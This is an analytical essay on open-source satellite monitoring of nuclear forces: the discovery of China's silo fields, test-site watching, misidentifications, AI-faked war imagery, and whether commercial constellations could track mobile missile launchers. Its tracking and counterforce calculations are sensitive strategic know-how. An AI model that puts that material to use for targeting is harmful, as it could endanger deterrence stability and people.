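Decker Eveleth, then an undergraduate at Reed College in Oregon, had mapped China's missile brigades as an intern at the James Martin Center. Jeffrey Lewis and friends of his in Washington had heard rumors that China was building silos faster than outsiders realized, and Lewis suggested that Eveleth take a look. Eveleth divided the terrain into a grid and searched Planet's 3 m images block by block for domes like those at Jilantai. He found a field of them near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis gives this account in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert* (2021), a podcast recorded just before the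 news broke.

If the rumors started with someone who had seen secret intelligence, Eveleth's search was not entirely independent of governments. But the rumors did not include the silos' location, and finding it was most of the work.

According to *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021), the field covers about 1,800 square kilometers and a typical high-resolution image covers about 78, so photographing the whole field once would have taken at least 23 high-resolution images. At Smartt and colleagues' fastest search rate, covering Inner Mongolia alone would take almost 13 years. Eveleth could search much faster because he was looking for one large, distinctive shape in mostly empty land.

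Yumen is next to a large wind farm, so Lewis and Eveleth looked for features that a wind farm would not have. They ordered high-resolution images of places where no dome had gone up yet and saw round pits. The sites were in a regular grid about 3 km apart, too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. Trenches, apparently for communications cables, ran from each of several bunkers to ten different sites. Eveleth said in *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?*, published in The National Interest, that no civilian project would really need so much infrastructure there.

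Others then looked for the same pattern. According to Arms Control Wonk's *A Second Silo Field* (2021), Eveleth's example inspired Matt Korda to search, and he found a second field near Hami in Xinjiang. Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third in Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia. The table draws on Lee's account and on Bugos and Masterson's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021).

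| Field | Made public in 2021 | Found by | Images searched | Silos first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | June 30 | Decker Eveleth | Planet, 3 m | 119 |
| Hami | July 26 | Matt Korda | Planet, 3 m | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner | August 12 | Rod Lee | Sentinel-2, 10 m | At least 29 |

Some of these numbers were partly forecasts. Only a few domes were standing at Hami when Korda found it, and the estimate of 110 came from the site's layout. Lee, in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, saw domes on 13 of his 29 sites. He expected at least 30 to 36 silos eventually, assuming China would keep deploying launchers in groups of 6 or 12. Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320.

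Lee's find is weaker evidence of what outsiders can do unaided, because he works for the American military. But the European Space Agency provides Sentinel-2 images for free, so anyone could check his find.

### How well the silo findings held up

Kristensen and Korda (2021) acknowledged that some people thought the structures near Yumen were wind turbines. By late 2021 the evidence against this was strong. Builders had removed more than 40 shelters across the sites, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes apparent silo hatches underneath, on raised mounds, with access roads wide enough for missile transporters to turn. US Strategic Command had also all but confirmed the discoveries, according to Good Authority.

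The suspicion about turbines had some basis. The Federation of American Scientists found another grid near Hanggin Banner that resembled a small silo field, but sharper images showed that it was for wind turbines.

On the podcast, Lewis wrongly said that all the construction at Yumen had taken place after February 2021. A closer look at older images showed that it had begun in March 2020, and he and Eveleth published a correction. The first 11 shelters at Yumen had solid roofs, which may be why someone searching for domes missed them.

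The images could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. Lewis thought China would probably move a smaller number of missiles among the silos, so that an attacker would have to target all of them. Eveleth, who had studied the same images, was neutral on the question.

People continue to make finds of this kind. Eveleth, who now works at the research organization CNA, used Planet images to locate the probable deployment site of the Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Busting the Burevestnik*. A Reuters investigation found more than 80 new concrete launch pads in the desert near Hami, according to National Security Journal. Reuters asked three independent analysts to interpret the images. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* reported a launcher that may hold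 several shorter-range missiles, but called the images "not conclusive".

### Nuclear test sites and a North Korean reactor

When analysts already know a site's location, their problem is working out what is happening there. Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, tried this for Open Nuclear Network at four nuclear test sites between July 2023 and March 2024. They first studied each site's history to learn what preparations for a test might look like. They then ordered images of the most important spots at 30 or 50 cm resolution, and used coarser optical and radar images to check whether work had started elsewhere. The Russian site is on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that is too dark for optical images from about November until February. For those months they ordered sharp radar images taken with similar settings, so that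 they could compare different dates precisely.

| Site | What the analysts saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | A few people and vehicles; one restored tunnel | On standby; a test might need little further work |
| Nevada, United States | Maintenance and modernization | Consistent with known American policy |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | At least six tunnels that looked usable from outside | Consistent with Russia's statements that it keeps the site ready |
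| Lop Nur, China | A new tunnel, vertical drilling and possible excavation for another facility | China wants to keep some ability to test; exact purpose unclear |

In *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification*, Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues (2025) saw no sign that any of the four countries they studied was about to conduct a test. This finding is useful, but it applies only to preparations large enough to see. They could not rule out very small nuclear explosions or subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. When these take place in a tunnel, they look almost the same from above as work with conventional explosives. The paper shows equipment being moved at a tunnel in Nevada after a chemical explosion in October 2023. Without other information, an analyst might not have known that the explosion was chemical.

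The British government helped pay for the 2024 study, but the analysts examined an American site along with the Russian, Chinese and North Korean ones. The complaint that outside analysts watch only Washington's rivals does not apply to this study.

Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment with HotSat-1, a thermal imaging satellite that SatVu launched in 2023. Imagery analysts and students compared its images with optical images and other public information, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating. The experiment was partly meant to prepare for automated analysis, but people made this judgment. Stanford HAI wrote at the time that very little AI-assisted analysis could offer unprompted insights, and that no software could tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons.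 AI models have improved greatly since then, but thermal images still show only that a plant is running, not what it is for.

### False claims and misreadings

In 2015, an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, claimed that the Iranian company Matiran had a secret centrifuge plant under its Tehran office. The group wanted to derail the nuclear deal that Iran was then negotiating. Lewis's team showed within a week that the evidence was false, according to Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*.

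Besides the missing excavation pit, the team noticed that the site had no ventilation structures and no electrical substation to power centrifuges. A 3D model showed that the building was too small for the equipment. The team also used social media and a location app to find someone who had visited the company, Matiran, which made secure documents such as identity cards. The visitor said that Matiran regularly brought in foreign contractors, which would be unusual at a secret nuclear site.

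The opposition group had also published a photograph of a lead-lined door, supposedly installed to contain radiation. The team traced the photograph to an Iranian manufacturer's advertising. Lewis explains in *How did commercial satellite imagery help us solve the Matiran mystery?* that windows in the full photograph proved the door was not underground. Satellite images helped the team identify the warehouse where the manufacturer had probably photographed the door. Lewis had high confidence that the photograph did not show a door at Matiran, but only moderate confidence about which building it showed. He also wrote that the satellite images alone cast serious doubt on the group's claim but did not disprove it.

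Former officials make mistakes too. One from the IAEA told the Associated Press that Syria was building a centrifuge plant, but independent analysts matched the building in the satellite image to photographs of a textile factory that East Germany had built. A German reporter later interviewed the engineer who had run the project.

Outside analysts have made similar errors. Defense One lists a livestock pen mistaken for an Indian nuclear test site and a hotel's round foundation mistaken for the start of a hidden nuclear facility. Amateurs published both claims before anyone corrected them.

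The most consequential error Defense One describes came in 2011, when a Georgetown University professor and a group of students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than American intelligence had estimated. Their analysis led to congressional hearings, and officials had to recheck estimates that were already right. Room for many weapons in a tunnel is not evidence that the weapons are there, and the same caution applies to the silos found in 2021.

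No one seems to have kept a full count of right and wrong findings, so it is impossible to give an error rate, and some errors may have gone unnoticed. The silo findings were more reliable than the known mistakes because analysts could compare more than 200 sites with one another and with Jilantai, and watch construction progress, rather than rely on a single ambiguous building.

### Second readers and stated confidence

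Puccioni and Ashdown explain in *Raising standards* that government analysts train for several months and that a second person generally has to check an analysis before it goes out. Outside government, few people are qualified to check this work, and some of them work for competing groups. Editors who can question most stories may not know what to ask about a satellite image.

Careful outside analysts also guard against error by looking for a second type of evidence, as Lewis's team did with the door, and by stating their uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists kept writing "suspected" and "probable" silos even as its confidence grew, and warned itself and its readers about confirmation bias. Lee called his site "likely". These words are useful only if readers notice them, and headlines can easily leave them out.

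Analysts can find it hard to decide whether to publish even a correct finding. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, an analyst at Jane's concluded from a satellite image that all the reactors were damaged, while the Japanese government was admitting damage to only two. Publishing would have informed people near the plant but might have caused panic during the evacuation. Puccioni and Ashdown suspect that North Korea timed a rocket launch in 2009 for the few minutes when a commercial satellite was overhead. An analyst who published that image might have given North Korea the publicity it wanted.

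The Stanley Foundation, now the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, held a meeting on such problems in Boulder, Colorado, in July 2019 with the One Earth Future Foundation, then the parent of Open Nuclear Network. Participants discussed professional accreditation, university courses and an association whose members would review one another's work. They did not agree on a code of ethics. The moderator, Subramaniam Vincent of Santa Clara University, said a code might have to wait until analysts had more experience.

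Since then, the guidance has mostly come through training. The Stanley Center taught ethics at a boot camp that the Federation of American Scientists held for new analysts in June 2025, and a second camp followed in Montreal a year later. Korda says that without such training, reckless or mistaken analysis could add to disinformation. But no one can stop an untrained person from publishing, and outside analysts face fewer consequences for mistakes than government analysts do.

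### Fabricated images

All these safeguards assume that the image is real, but many satellite images on social media during the American and Israeli war with Iran in March 2026 were fake. The Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the first picture was a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, taken in February 2025. AI had generated the damage in the second. AFP reported in Dawn that buildings had changed shape between the two pictures, but a row of parked cars had not moved.

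Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic satellite images showed damage there, so someone who checked only whether the base had been hit might have accepted the fake image.

Fact-checkers exposed other fakes too. A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the watermark of Google's Gemini in one corner. Another, supposedly showing that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted outline of an aircraft, contained meaningless coordinates. AFP also detected SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. In a third, every plume of smoke over a Qatari refinery was at nearly the same stage, because the forger had copied one plume several times. An account posing as the Chinese company MizarVision had posted that picture with the company's watermark.

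A watermark from an AI company is good evidence that an image is fake, but the absence of one proves very little. Anyone can crop out a visible mark, and SynthID identifies only images made with Google's tools. The open-source researcher Brady Africk told AFP that people seemed to have made some of the fakes by manually pasting damage onto a real picture. A satellite company's mark is even less reliable as proof that an image is genuine, because a forger can copy it. Detection software helps only a little. One program rated the picture with the Gemini mark as AI-generated with 73 percent confidence, and DW warned that such programs also flag real images.

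The best check on a suspect image is another image of the same place. Vantor used its own pictures to show that images of a burning passenger terminal in Niamey, Niger, were false. Such checks were harder during the Iran war because several companies had restricted access to their images, and DW thinks the shortage encouraged forgers.

A fake silo field would be much harder to pass off as real than a fake explosion. Skeptics could compare images of Yumen taken by several companies over more than a year, and a forger would have had to alter all of them or explain the differences. The greater danger is a fake picture of a single launcher or damaged base during a crisis, when leaders may react before anyone has a second image.

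### How much machine learning contributed

No account of these discoveries describes a machine-learning model detecting the site first. Eveleth's search is the clearest case, because Lewis described it in detail within days. Later work on the silo fields also relied on people. *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* (Faust, 2022) examines the geography of the three fields to help analysts decide where to look for the next one.

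Software might have found some sites earlier. In 2018 the James Martin Center noticed major construction at the Saudi missile base near Dawadmi and identified it as a ballistic missile factory supplied by China. The construction had been visible since late 2014 in free 30 m Landsat images. According to Trajectory Magazine, the center's analysts later tested whether software could have alerted them. A commercial change-detection program marked only differences in shadow. The analysts then used software to sort the pixels into 30 groups by reflected light, and one group consisted mostly of buildings and disturbed earth. Comparing that group in images from 2013 and 2014 revealed the construction.

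This simple form of machine learning could have prompted someone to look more closely almost four years earlier. But the analysts already knew the answer when they ran the test, and they chose the group that matched it. They did not report how often the method would raise false alarms at other sites.

Two other projects produced a demonstration and a tool rather than discoveries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American research group, applied machine learning to public records instead of images. NTI says the project shows that this is a viable way to detect nuclear proliferation. The investigative group Bellingcat offers a Radar Interference Tracker for locating active military radars. It relies on the interference that a radar on the ground can cause in a radar satellite's images, which people can look for without a trained detector.

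Machine learning has contributed little to the public record so far. That record may understate its use, since analysts do not always describe their software and intelligence agencies rarely describe theirs. Korda says that AI-enabled software already helps analysts detect very small changes in radar images. Most of the best-documented finds also date from 2019 to 2024, before the latest models were released.

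Eveleth found the construction at Yumen 15 months after it began, but the case suggests that a detector would not necessarily have done better. A detector trained on domes might have missed the first 11 shelters, as he did. One trained on solid roofs would have had only a handful of known examples, at Jilantai, to learn from.

A single well-documented discovery would change this assessment. A group would have to show that its detector flagged a place no one suspected, that it did so before any tip, and that sharper images then confirmed a weapons site there. The group would also need to publish everything else the detector flagged in the same search, because a correct result means much less if it was one of 50,000.

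## Whether commercial satellites can track mobile missiles

Commercial satellites cannot yet follow a moving launcher closely enough for anyone to strike it. They can help with easier tasks, some of which could also matter in a crisis.

Finding silos is the easiest task because they don't move and an analyst can spend months searching. Counting launchers at a known base requires sharp images taken while the vehicles are outdoors. Detecting that launchers have left requires frequent images of the base, and an empty parking space may only mean that crews have moved the vehicles into a shed. Following a launcher after it leaves requires repeatedly finding it again before it gets too far from its last known position.

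The fear that monitoring weakens retaliatory forces rests mainly, but not entirely, on the possibility that launchers could be followed. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that a state might detect an adversary's preparations to send mobile forces out of their bases. If it believed war was imminent, it would have a reason to attack before they left. Images of a few known bases could reveal those preparations even if no one could track the launchers on the road.

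### How often the satellites pass

*Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Moric, 2022) listed 300 optical and radar satellites operating in September 2021 that had a resolution of 5 m or better and supplied images to the public. Moric simulated them as a single constellation and found the average gaps between images given earlier, under six hours for optical and under two for radar. He concluded that this constellation could image China's new silo fields every few hours, in enough detail to detect construction and missile loading.

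That is good evidence about silos, but the assumptions are too generous for mobile launchers. No customer can direct all 300 satellites. Moric's online supplement includes Chinese and Russian systems, whose operators are unlikely to help anyone follow Chinese or Russian missiles. Many of the satellites also take low-resolution images. He identified 138 of Planet's small Dove satellites, which have a resolution of 3.7 m, from images they took over five days in October 2021. If the 300 include these, they make up nearly half the total. A launcher 20 m long would be only five or six pixels long in their images, enough to suggest a large vehicle but not to identify it.

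Averages are also misleading, because most of the satellites cross a given place at about the same local time each day. This makes images easier to compare, since the shadows match, but it bunches the passes together and leaves longer gaps.

Commercial fleets have improved a lot since 2021. That year, the American company BlackSky had eight satellites with a resolution of about 1 m. It now advertises 35 cm images and revisit times under 90 minutes (BlackSky, 2025). ICEYE's best radar resolution has gone from 1 m to 16 cm. Vantor plans a constellation with a 15-minute revisit time. Launches are due to start in 2027, but the company expects to complete the constellation some time after 2029, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026).

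Those gains do not help optical satellites see at night or through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these satellites can observe land only about 30 percent of the time, and far less in some places and seasons. They checked hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases in 2021 and found that optical satellites could have observed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

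### How far a launcher can go

A launcher driving at 40 km/h could, after *t* hours, be anywhere within 40*t* km of its last known position, an area of π(40*t*)² square kilometers. Doubling the time quadruples the area. The table gives this area for several of the gaps above.

| Time since last sighting | Example of such a gap | Farthest distance | Area, if it can go anywhere | Road to search, if there is only one |
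|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Vantor's plan for after 2029 | 10 km | 310 km² | 20 km |
| 90 minutes | BlackSky's advertised maximum | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 120 km |
| 2 hours | Moric's upper figure for radar | 80 km | 20,100 km² | 160 km |
| 6 hours | Moric's upper figure for optical | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 480 km |

A launcher that travels at 40 km/h for one hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometers if it could cross any ground. This is an upper limit, because launchers are heavy, and rivers, steep slopes, soft ground and weak bridges rule out much of the land around a base. If four roads lead out of the base and have no side roads, the launcher must be somewhere along 160 km of road. Allowing 100 m on each side for parking leaves 32 square kilometers to search. Side roads and forest tracks quickly increase this area, so it depends on the road network as much as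 on the launcher's speed.

False alarms are much easier to manage when the search area is small. The single-launcher detector that Cannaday and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the images that contained no launcher. At that rate, searching the full 5,000 square kilometers would produce about 118,000 false alarms, and a person working at the pace of the novices in the Chinese missile-site search would need 40 hours to check them. Searching only the four roads would produce about 750, which the same person could check in a quarter of an hour, though the launcher could drive another 10 km in that time.

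Images also take time to deliver. In 2021 Vantor, then called Maxar, promised to deliver images a median of under an hour after taking them, and Planet promised a few hours. An attacker would also have to allow for its missiles' flight time, which Fetter and Sankaran put at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. If the image is an hour old and the flight takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 km of where it was photographed by the time the warhead arrives.

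The attacker cannot easily correct for the launcher's movement once the missile is in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target positions after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. The alternative is to strike everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes between several and a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, more than twice what New START allowed either side to deploy.

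### Radar constellations

Continuous tracking would therefore need radar, which can make images or detect moving vehicles by how their motion shifts the frequency of the echo. Canada's RADARSAT-2, whose images Maxar sold commercially, has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 km/h. Motion detection cannot find a launcher that has stopped, so tracking also requires images.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined designs for a military satellite system to track mobile launchers. The most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it could have imaged a given area at 1 m resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time, with an average response time of seven minutes. Raising that coverage to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites,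 with each additional satellite costing roughly $1 billion.

Commercial radar satellites are far cheaper. ICEYE's cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers ground about 100 times more slowly than the satellites in the 2007 design. Matching the search rate of those 21 satellites would take about 2,100 of ICEYE's, at a cost of $10 billion to $21 billion before launch and operation. ICEYE had 18 satellites when Fetter and Sankaran wrote. The comparison is rough, because systems with equal search rates may not detect slow vehicles equally well, but it suggests that a large state could now afford such a system.

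In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald reached a less worrying conclusion, that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less safe. MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites searching for launchers, modeled the tracker's uncertainty about the launchers' positions, and worked out what attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power would require. Tracking took at least 50 satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could defeat it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

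Falling satellite prices have weakened the argument about cost, and AI may weaken it further. pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that nuclear first strikes become feasible if AI makes large space systems much cheaper and speeds up military research. The argument about countermeasures holds up better. AI can also improve decoys, camouflage and jamming, and some disguises leave very little for a detector to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile launcher that looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran think even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real semi-trucks on Soviet highways.

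### What machine learning changes

Using machine learning to read images faster helps most when satellites already pass often. If they pass every 15 minutes and a person needs an hour to read each image, a launcher could be anywhere in about 7,900 square kilometers when the next result arrives. Software that reads the image in one minute cuts that area by 95 percent, to about 360 square kilometers. If the satellites pass every six hours, the same software cuts the area by only 26 percent. Faster reading would therefore help a state with a dense constellation much more than it helps outside analysts today.

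Software can also handle tipping and cueing between satellites. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes such a system watching a suspicious container ship. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that software for detecting changes and monitoring objects, including launchers, is already mature, and that American agencies still read too many images by hand. However, a container ship is much easier to track than a launcher because it is far larger and has nowhere to hide at sea.

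Pierson also explains why a detector good enough for an analyst may not be good enough for an attacker. An analyst may only need to know that a vehicle is a tank, but an attacker may need to know which model it is. Identifying the model requires detailed training examples, which go out of date as the other side changes its equipment and methods of deception. Fetter and Sankaran add that states may not practice all their countermeasures in peacetime. An attacker would then have little reason to trust that its software would work in a real attack.

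Software cannot change a satellite's orbit or remove cloud cover, and a detector cannot find a launcher that is inside a tunnel when the satellite passes.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 tested how well states, rather than commercial companies, can find mobile launchers. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* calls Israel's June 2025 campaign arguably the first to destroy launchers from the air on a large scale. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Iran's air defenses were too weak to protect launchers leaving their underground bases, so Israeli aircraft could strike both the launchers and the tunnel entrances. Ynet reported that drones did much of the detection in the 2026 war, and that the difficulty was catching launchers in the short time they spent outside.

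Estimates of how many of Iran's missile launchers survived the 2026 strikes vary widely. After about five weeks of strikes, American intelligence estimated that roughly half were intact, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Two of their sources said the launchers were hard to track because Iranian crews had succeeded in moving them after firing. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". Israeli officials put the surviving share at 20 to 25 percent but did not count launchers trapped underground.

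Israel's final figures help explain the difference. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed or disabled about 330 of 470 launchers, with more than 230 destroyed and about 100 sealed in tunnels. If Iran dug out all 100, it would have about half the original 470. By May, American assessments put the share of launchers that Iran could still field at about 70 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Digging out those 100 would not be enough to reach that share, so the Americans may have been counting more types of launcher than Israel, whose figures mainly covered long-range missiles. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) says that imprecise definitions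 and selective reporting have distorted the debate.

Even by the Israeli figures, two well-equipped militaries had not destroyed or trapped about 140 launchers after weeks of flying drones and aircraft over the country. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to do far better, and much faster. It could use nuclear weapons, which do not require such precise target locations, but it would have no drones over Russia or China, at least at first.

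### Whose forces would be exposed first

Outside analysts would probably be among the last to track launchers, well after the American military, which also has aircraft and intercepted signals. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before Fetter and Sankaran wrote, as part of a push to use satellites for military surveillance and targeting. Governments can also get more from commercial satellites than outside analysts can. Under a program that Maxar offered in 2021, customers with their own ground stations could control a satellite's sensor during reserved periods and receive the images directly.

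Commercial services make the most difference to states with few satellites of their own. They might let such a state watch a neighbor's missile bases for the first time, though it would still need weapons that could reach a launcher quickly.

Small forces in small countries are most at risk. North Korea has far less room to hide its launchers than Russia or China, and fewer launchers for an attacker to find. Newer nuclear states in Asia and the Middle East also rely most heavily on mobile missiles, according to FPRI's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016). The United States would lose the least from such tracking, because all its ICBMs are in silos.

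In *Nuclear Stability in a World with Overhead Transparency* (2023), Moric expects that states may soon be able to locate mobile launchers by combining persistent monitoring with years of past observations. Even after finding them, he argues, an attacker would have to destroy every launcher at once, along with the other side's silos, bombers, submarines and command posts, and he thinks even the United States has too few weapons for that. A prolonged crisis would make it harder because the other side would put its forces on alert, creating more targets.

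Moric's argument is convincing for Russia and increasingly for China, but much less so for a state with a few dozen launchers and no missile submarines at sea. Moric also assumes that any chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, but Press points out that most nuclear-armed states do not plan on that basis.

### A measurement that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the chance that a tracker knows where every launcher is at the same moment. Suppose it can locate each launcher 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would locate all the launchers in a force of ten 35 percent of the time, but all those in a force of 100 only 0.003 percent of the time. If it could locate each launcher 99 percent of the time, those figures would rise to 90 and 37 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because cloud or clear skies can affect many launchers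 at once, so the chance of locating them all has to be estimated from observation.

Researchers could measure how well commercial satellites can track mobile missiles by using trucks as stand-ins. They could put GPS recorders in 20 large trucks and have the drivers follow realistic routes for several months, including at night and in bad weather, with stops under cover. A separate team would try to follow the trucks using only images and software that anyone can buy. At random times, the team would state where each truck was and how sure it was, and the organizers would compare its answers with the GPS records. The trial should include similar trucks that are not targets and record what the images cost and how long they took to arrive.

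Evidence about commercial satellites would not show what governments can do with secret ones. An example proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) suggests getting around this by calculating, from the basic physics of radar, the smallest number of ideal satellites that could close the gaps left by night and cloud over Russia, China and North Korea. A state with fewer radar satellites than that minimum cannot be watching continuously, however good its secret technology is.

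## What follows when findings are published

Publishing a satellite finding can make people more cautious or more willing to use force, depending on what the images show. There is much less evidence about how governments react, and the two strongest studies do not measure this directly. The two most informative cases, China's silo fields in 2021 and a Chinese company's pictures of American bases in 2026, can each be explained in more than one way.

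### Experiments and statistics

In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments to study what they call the disclosure decision: whether, when and how to release sensitive information about another country. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between their answers is good evidence that the information caused it.

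Commercial images shifted opinion among the Americans surveyed. Depending on what they showed, they weakened or strengthened the effect of the government's statements. The images could therefore restrain a government that was exaggerating a threat or, as Al-Sayed noted, raise support for force.

Opinion about an imaginary crisis is a weak guide to policy in a real one. People who have just read a scenario may react more strongly than people who glance at a headline, and leaders can ignore both. The results also provide little evidence about Russia or China, whose leaders depend less on public opinion.

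Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos open with the example of North Korea. After meeting Kim Jong Un in 2018, President Trump tweeted that the country was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports carried commercial images of 13 hidden North Korean missile bases. The images made Trump's claim harder to defend, but he still met Kim again in February 2019. After that summit failed, new images showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled, and Trump acknowledged that its arsenal had grown.

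Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared a record of militarized disputes between states from 1950 to 2010 with data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they argue that satellites make most invasions less likely to succeed because they make surprise attacks harder. They conclude that the spread of satellites appears to have made the world more peaceful.

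This finding is encouraging for supporters of public monitoring, but it concerns state-owned satellites. A government that sees an attack coming can prepare without revealing what it knows. Publication gives the same warning to countries that have no satellites, but it also informs the attacker and everyone else. Cause and effect are also harder to separate than in an experiment. The first countries to operate these satellites, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which discourage invasion by themselves. Statistical controls can only partly account for such differences.

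Public warning does not always prevent an attack. Newspapers printed commercial satellite images of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine for months before the February 2022 invasion. This case does not refute an average effect over 60 years, since attacks that never happened leave little evidence, but it suggests that the effect depends on whether the attacker needs surprise.

### After the silo fields became public

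China's silo fields are the best case for tracing what follows a peacetime disclosure, because the publication date is known and the governments involved had years to respond.

American officials reacted within a day. Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, called the buildup concerning and urged Beijing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks. When the second field became public in July 2021, US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, posted that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

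China did not explain the silo fields. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces and said it was only modernizing them. Construction continued. There is no sign that publication made China build fewer silos, and no good evidence that it made China build more. Work at Yumen was under way long before the field became public, so publicity cannot have prompted the original decision to build.

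The silos soon became part of the argument in Washington about how many nuclear weapons the United States needs. In its 2020 report on China's military, the Pentagon had put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. In November 2021 it forecast up to 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. In early 2023 Strategic Command told Congress that China had more launchers for land-based ICBMs than the United States, a count that included empty silos. Republican leaders on the armed services committees cited this as a reason to strengthen American forces. That October a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended preparing to put more warheads on existing missiles.

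Most of this would probably have happened without the outside analysts. The Pentagon and the commission had classified information, and Strategic Command's commander had warned the Senate about China's nuclear growth in April 2021, two months before the first field became public. The programs to replace America's land-based missiles, bombers and missile submarines were already years old. If the Pentagon would have disclosed the fields in its November report anyway, the analysts brought the public debate forward by about four months.

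Satellite images changed what people could argue about. The public has to take a forecast of 1,000 warheads on trust, but anyone could buy an image of a silo field. Those who wanted a larger American force could point to more than 200 new silos, while skeptics could respond that the silos might be empty. The skeptics were partly right. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, about a third of the 320 that Korda counts.

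China refused to join American and Russian arms control negotiations in 2019 and 2020, before the silo images were published. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended the discussions the following July, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Any effect the silo images had on diplomacy was too small to detect alongside disputes of that kind.

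This record supports the skeptics' view more than either of the others, provided that American intelligence had already found and understood the fields.

### A Chinese company and American bases

The case that worries critics most is unrelated to nuclear weapons. In late February 2026, as American forces gathered in the Middle East, the company MizarVision began posting satellite images of them with the aircraft and equipment labeled. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and MizarVision kept posting during the war.

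MizarVision was founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2021. It operates no satellites, according to FlightGlobal. It uses AI to find what is of military interest in other companies' images and in signals from ships and aircraft. *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous* (Duveiller, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes software that counts aircraft, follows their movements, and locates hangars, fuel depots, missile batteries, radar sites and troop concentrations.

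Detecting aircraft at air bases is much easier than broad area search because the bases are well known, the aircraft are large, and many of them stand in rows on bare concrete. A person could label one such image in a few minutes. Software becomes valuable when someone wants to label every new image of many bases.

Someone in China's defense industry who knows MizarVision's platform told the Washington Post that the company differed from Western firms by specifically tracking the American military. The Post's report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Western analysts, by contrast, have drawn criticism for watching mainly Washington's rivals.

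MizarVision's motives seem to have been at least partly commercial. The company boasts on its website of having "exposed" how American carrier groups refuel, and says it foresaw the American operation against Venezuela's president months ahead. The Wall Street Journal could not verify the company's claims, according to a report carried by To Vima. MizarVision holds a certificate that Chinese firms need to supply the military, but that does not show that the military ordered the posts.

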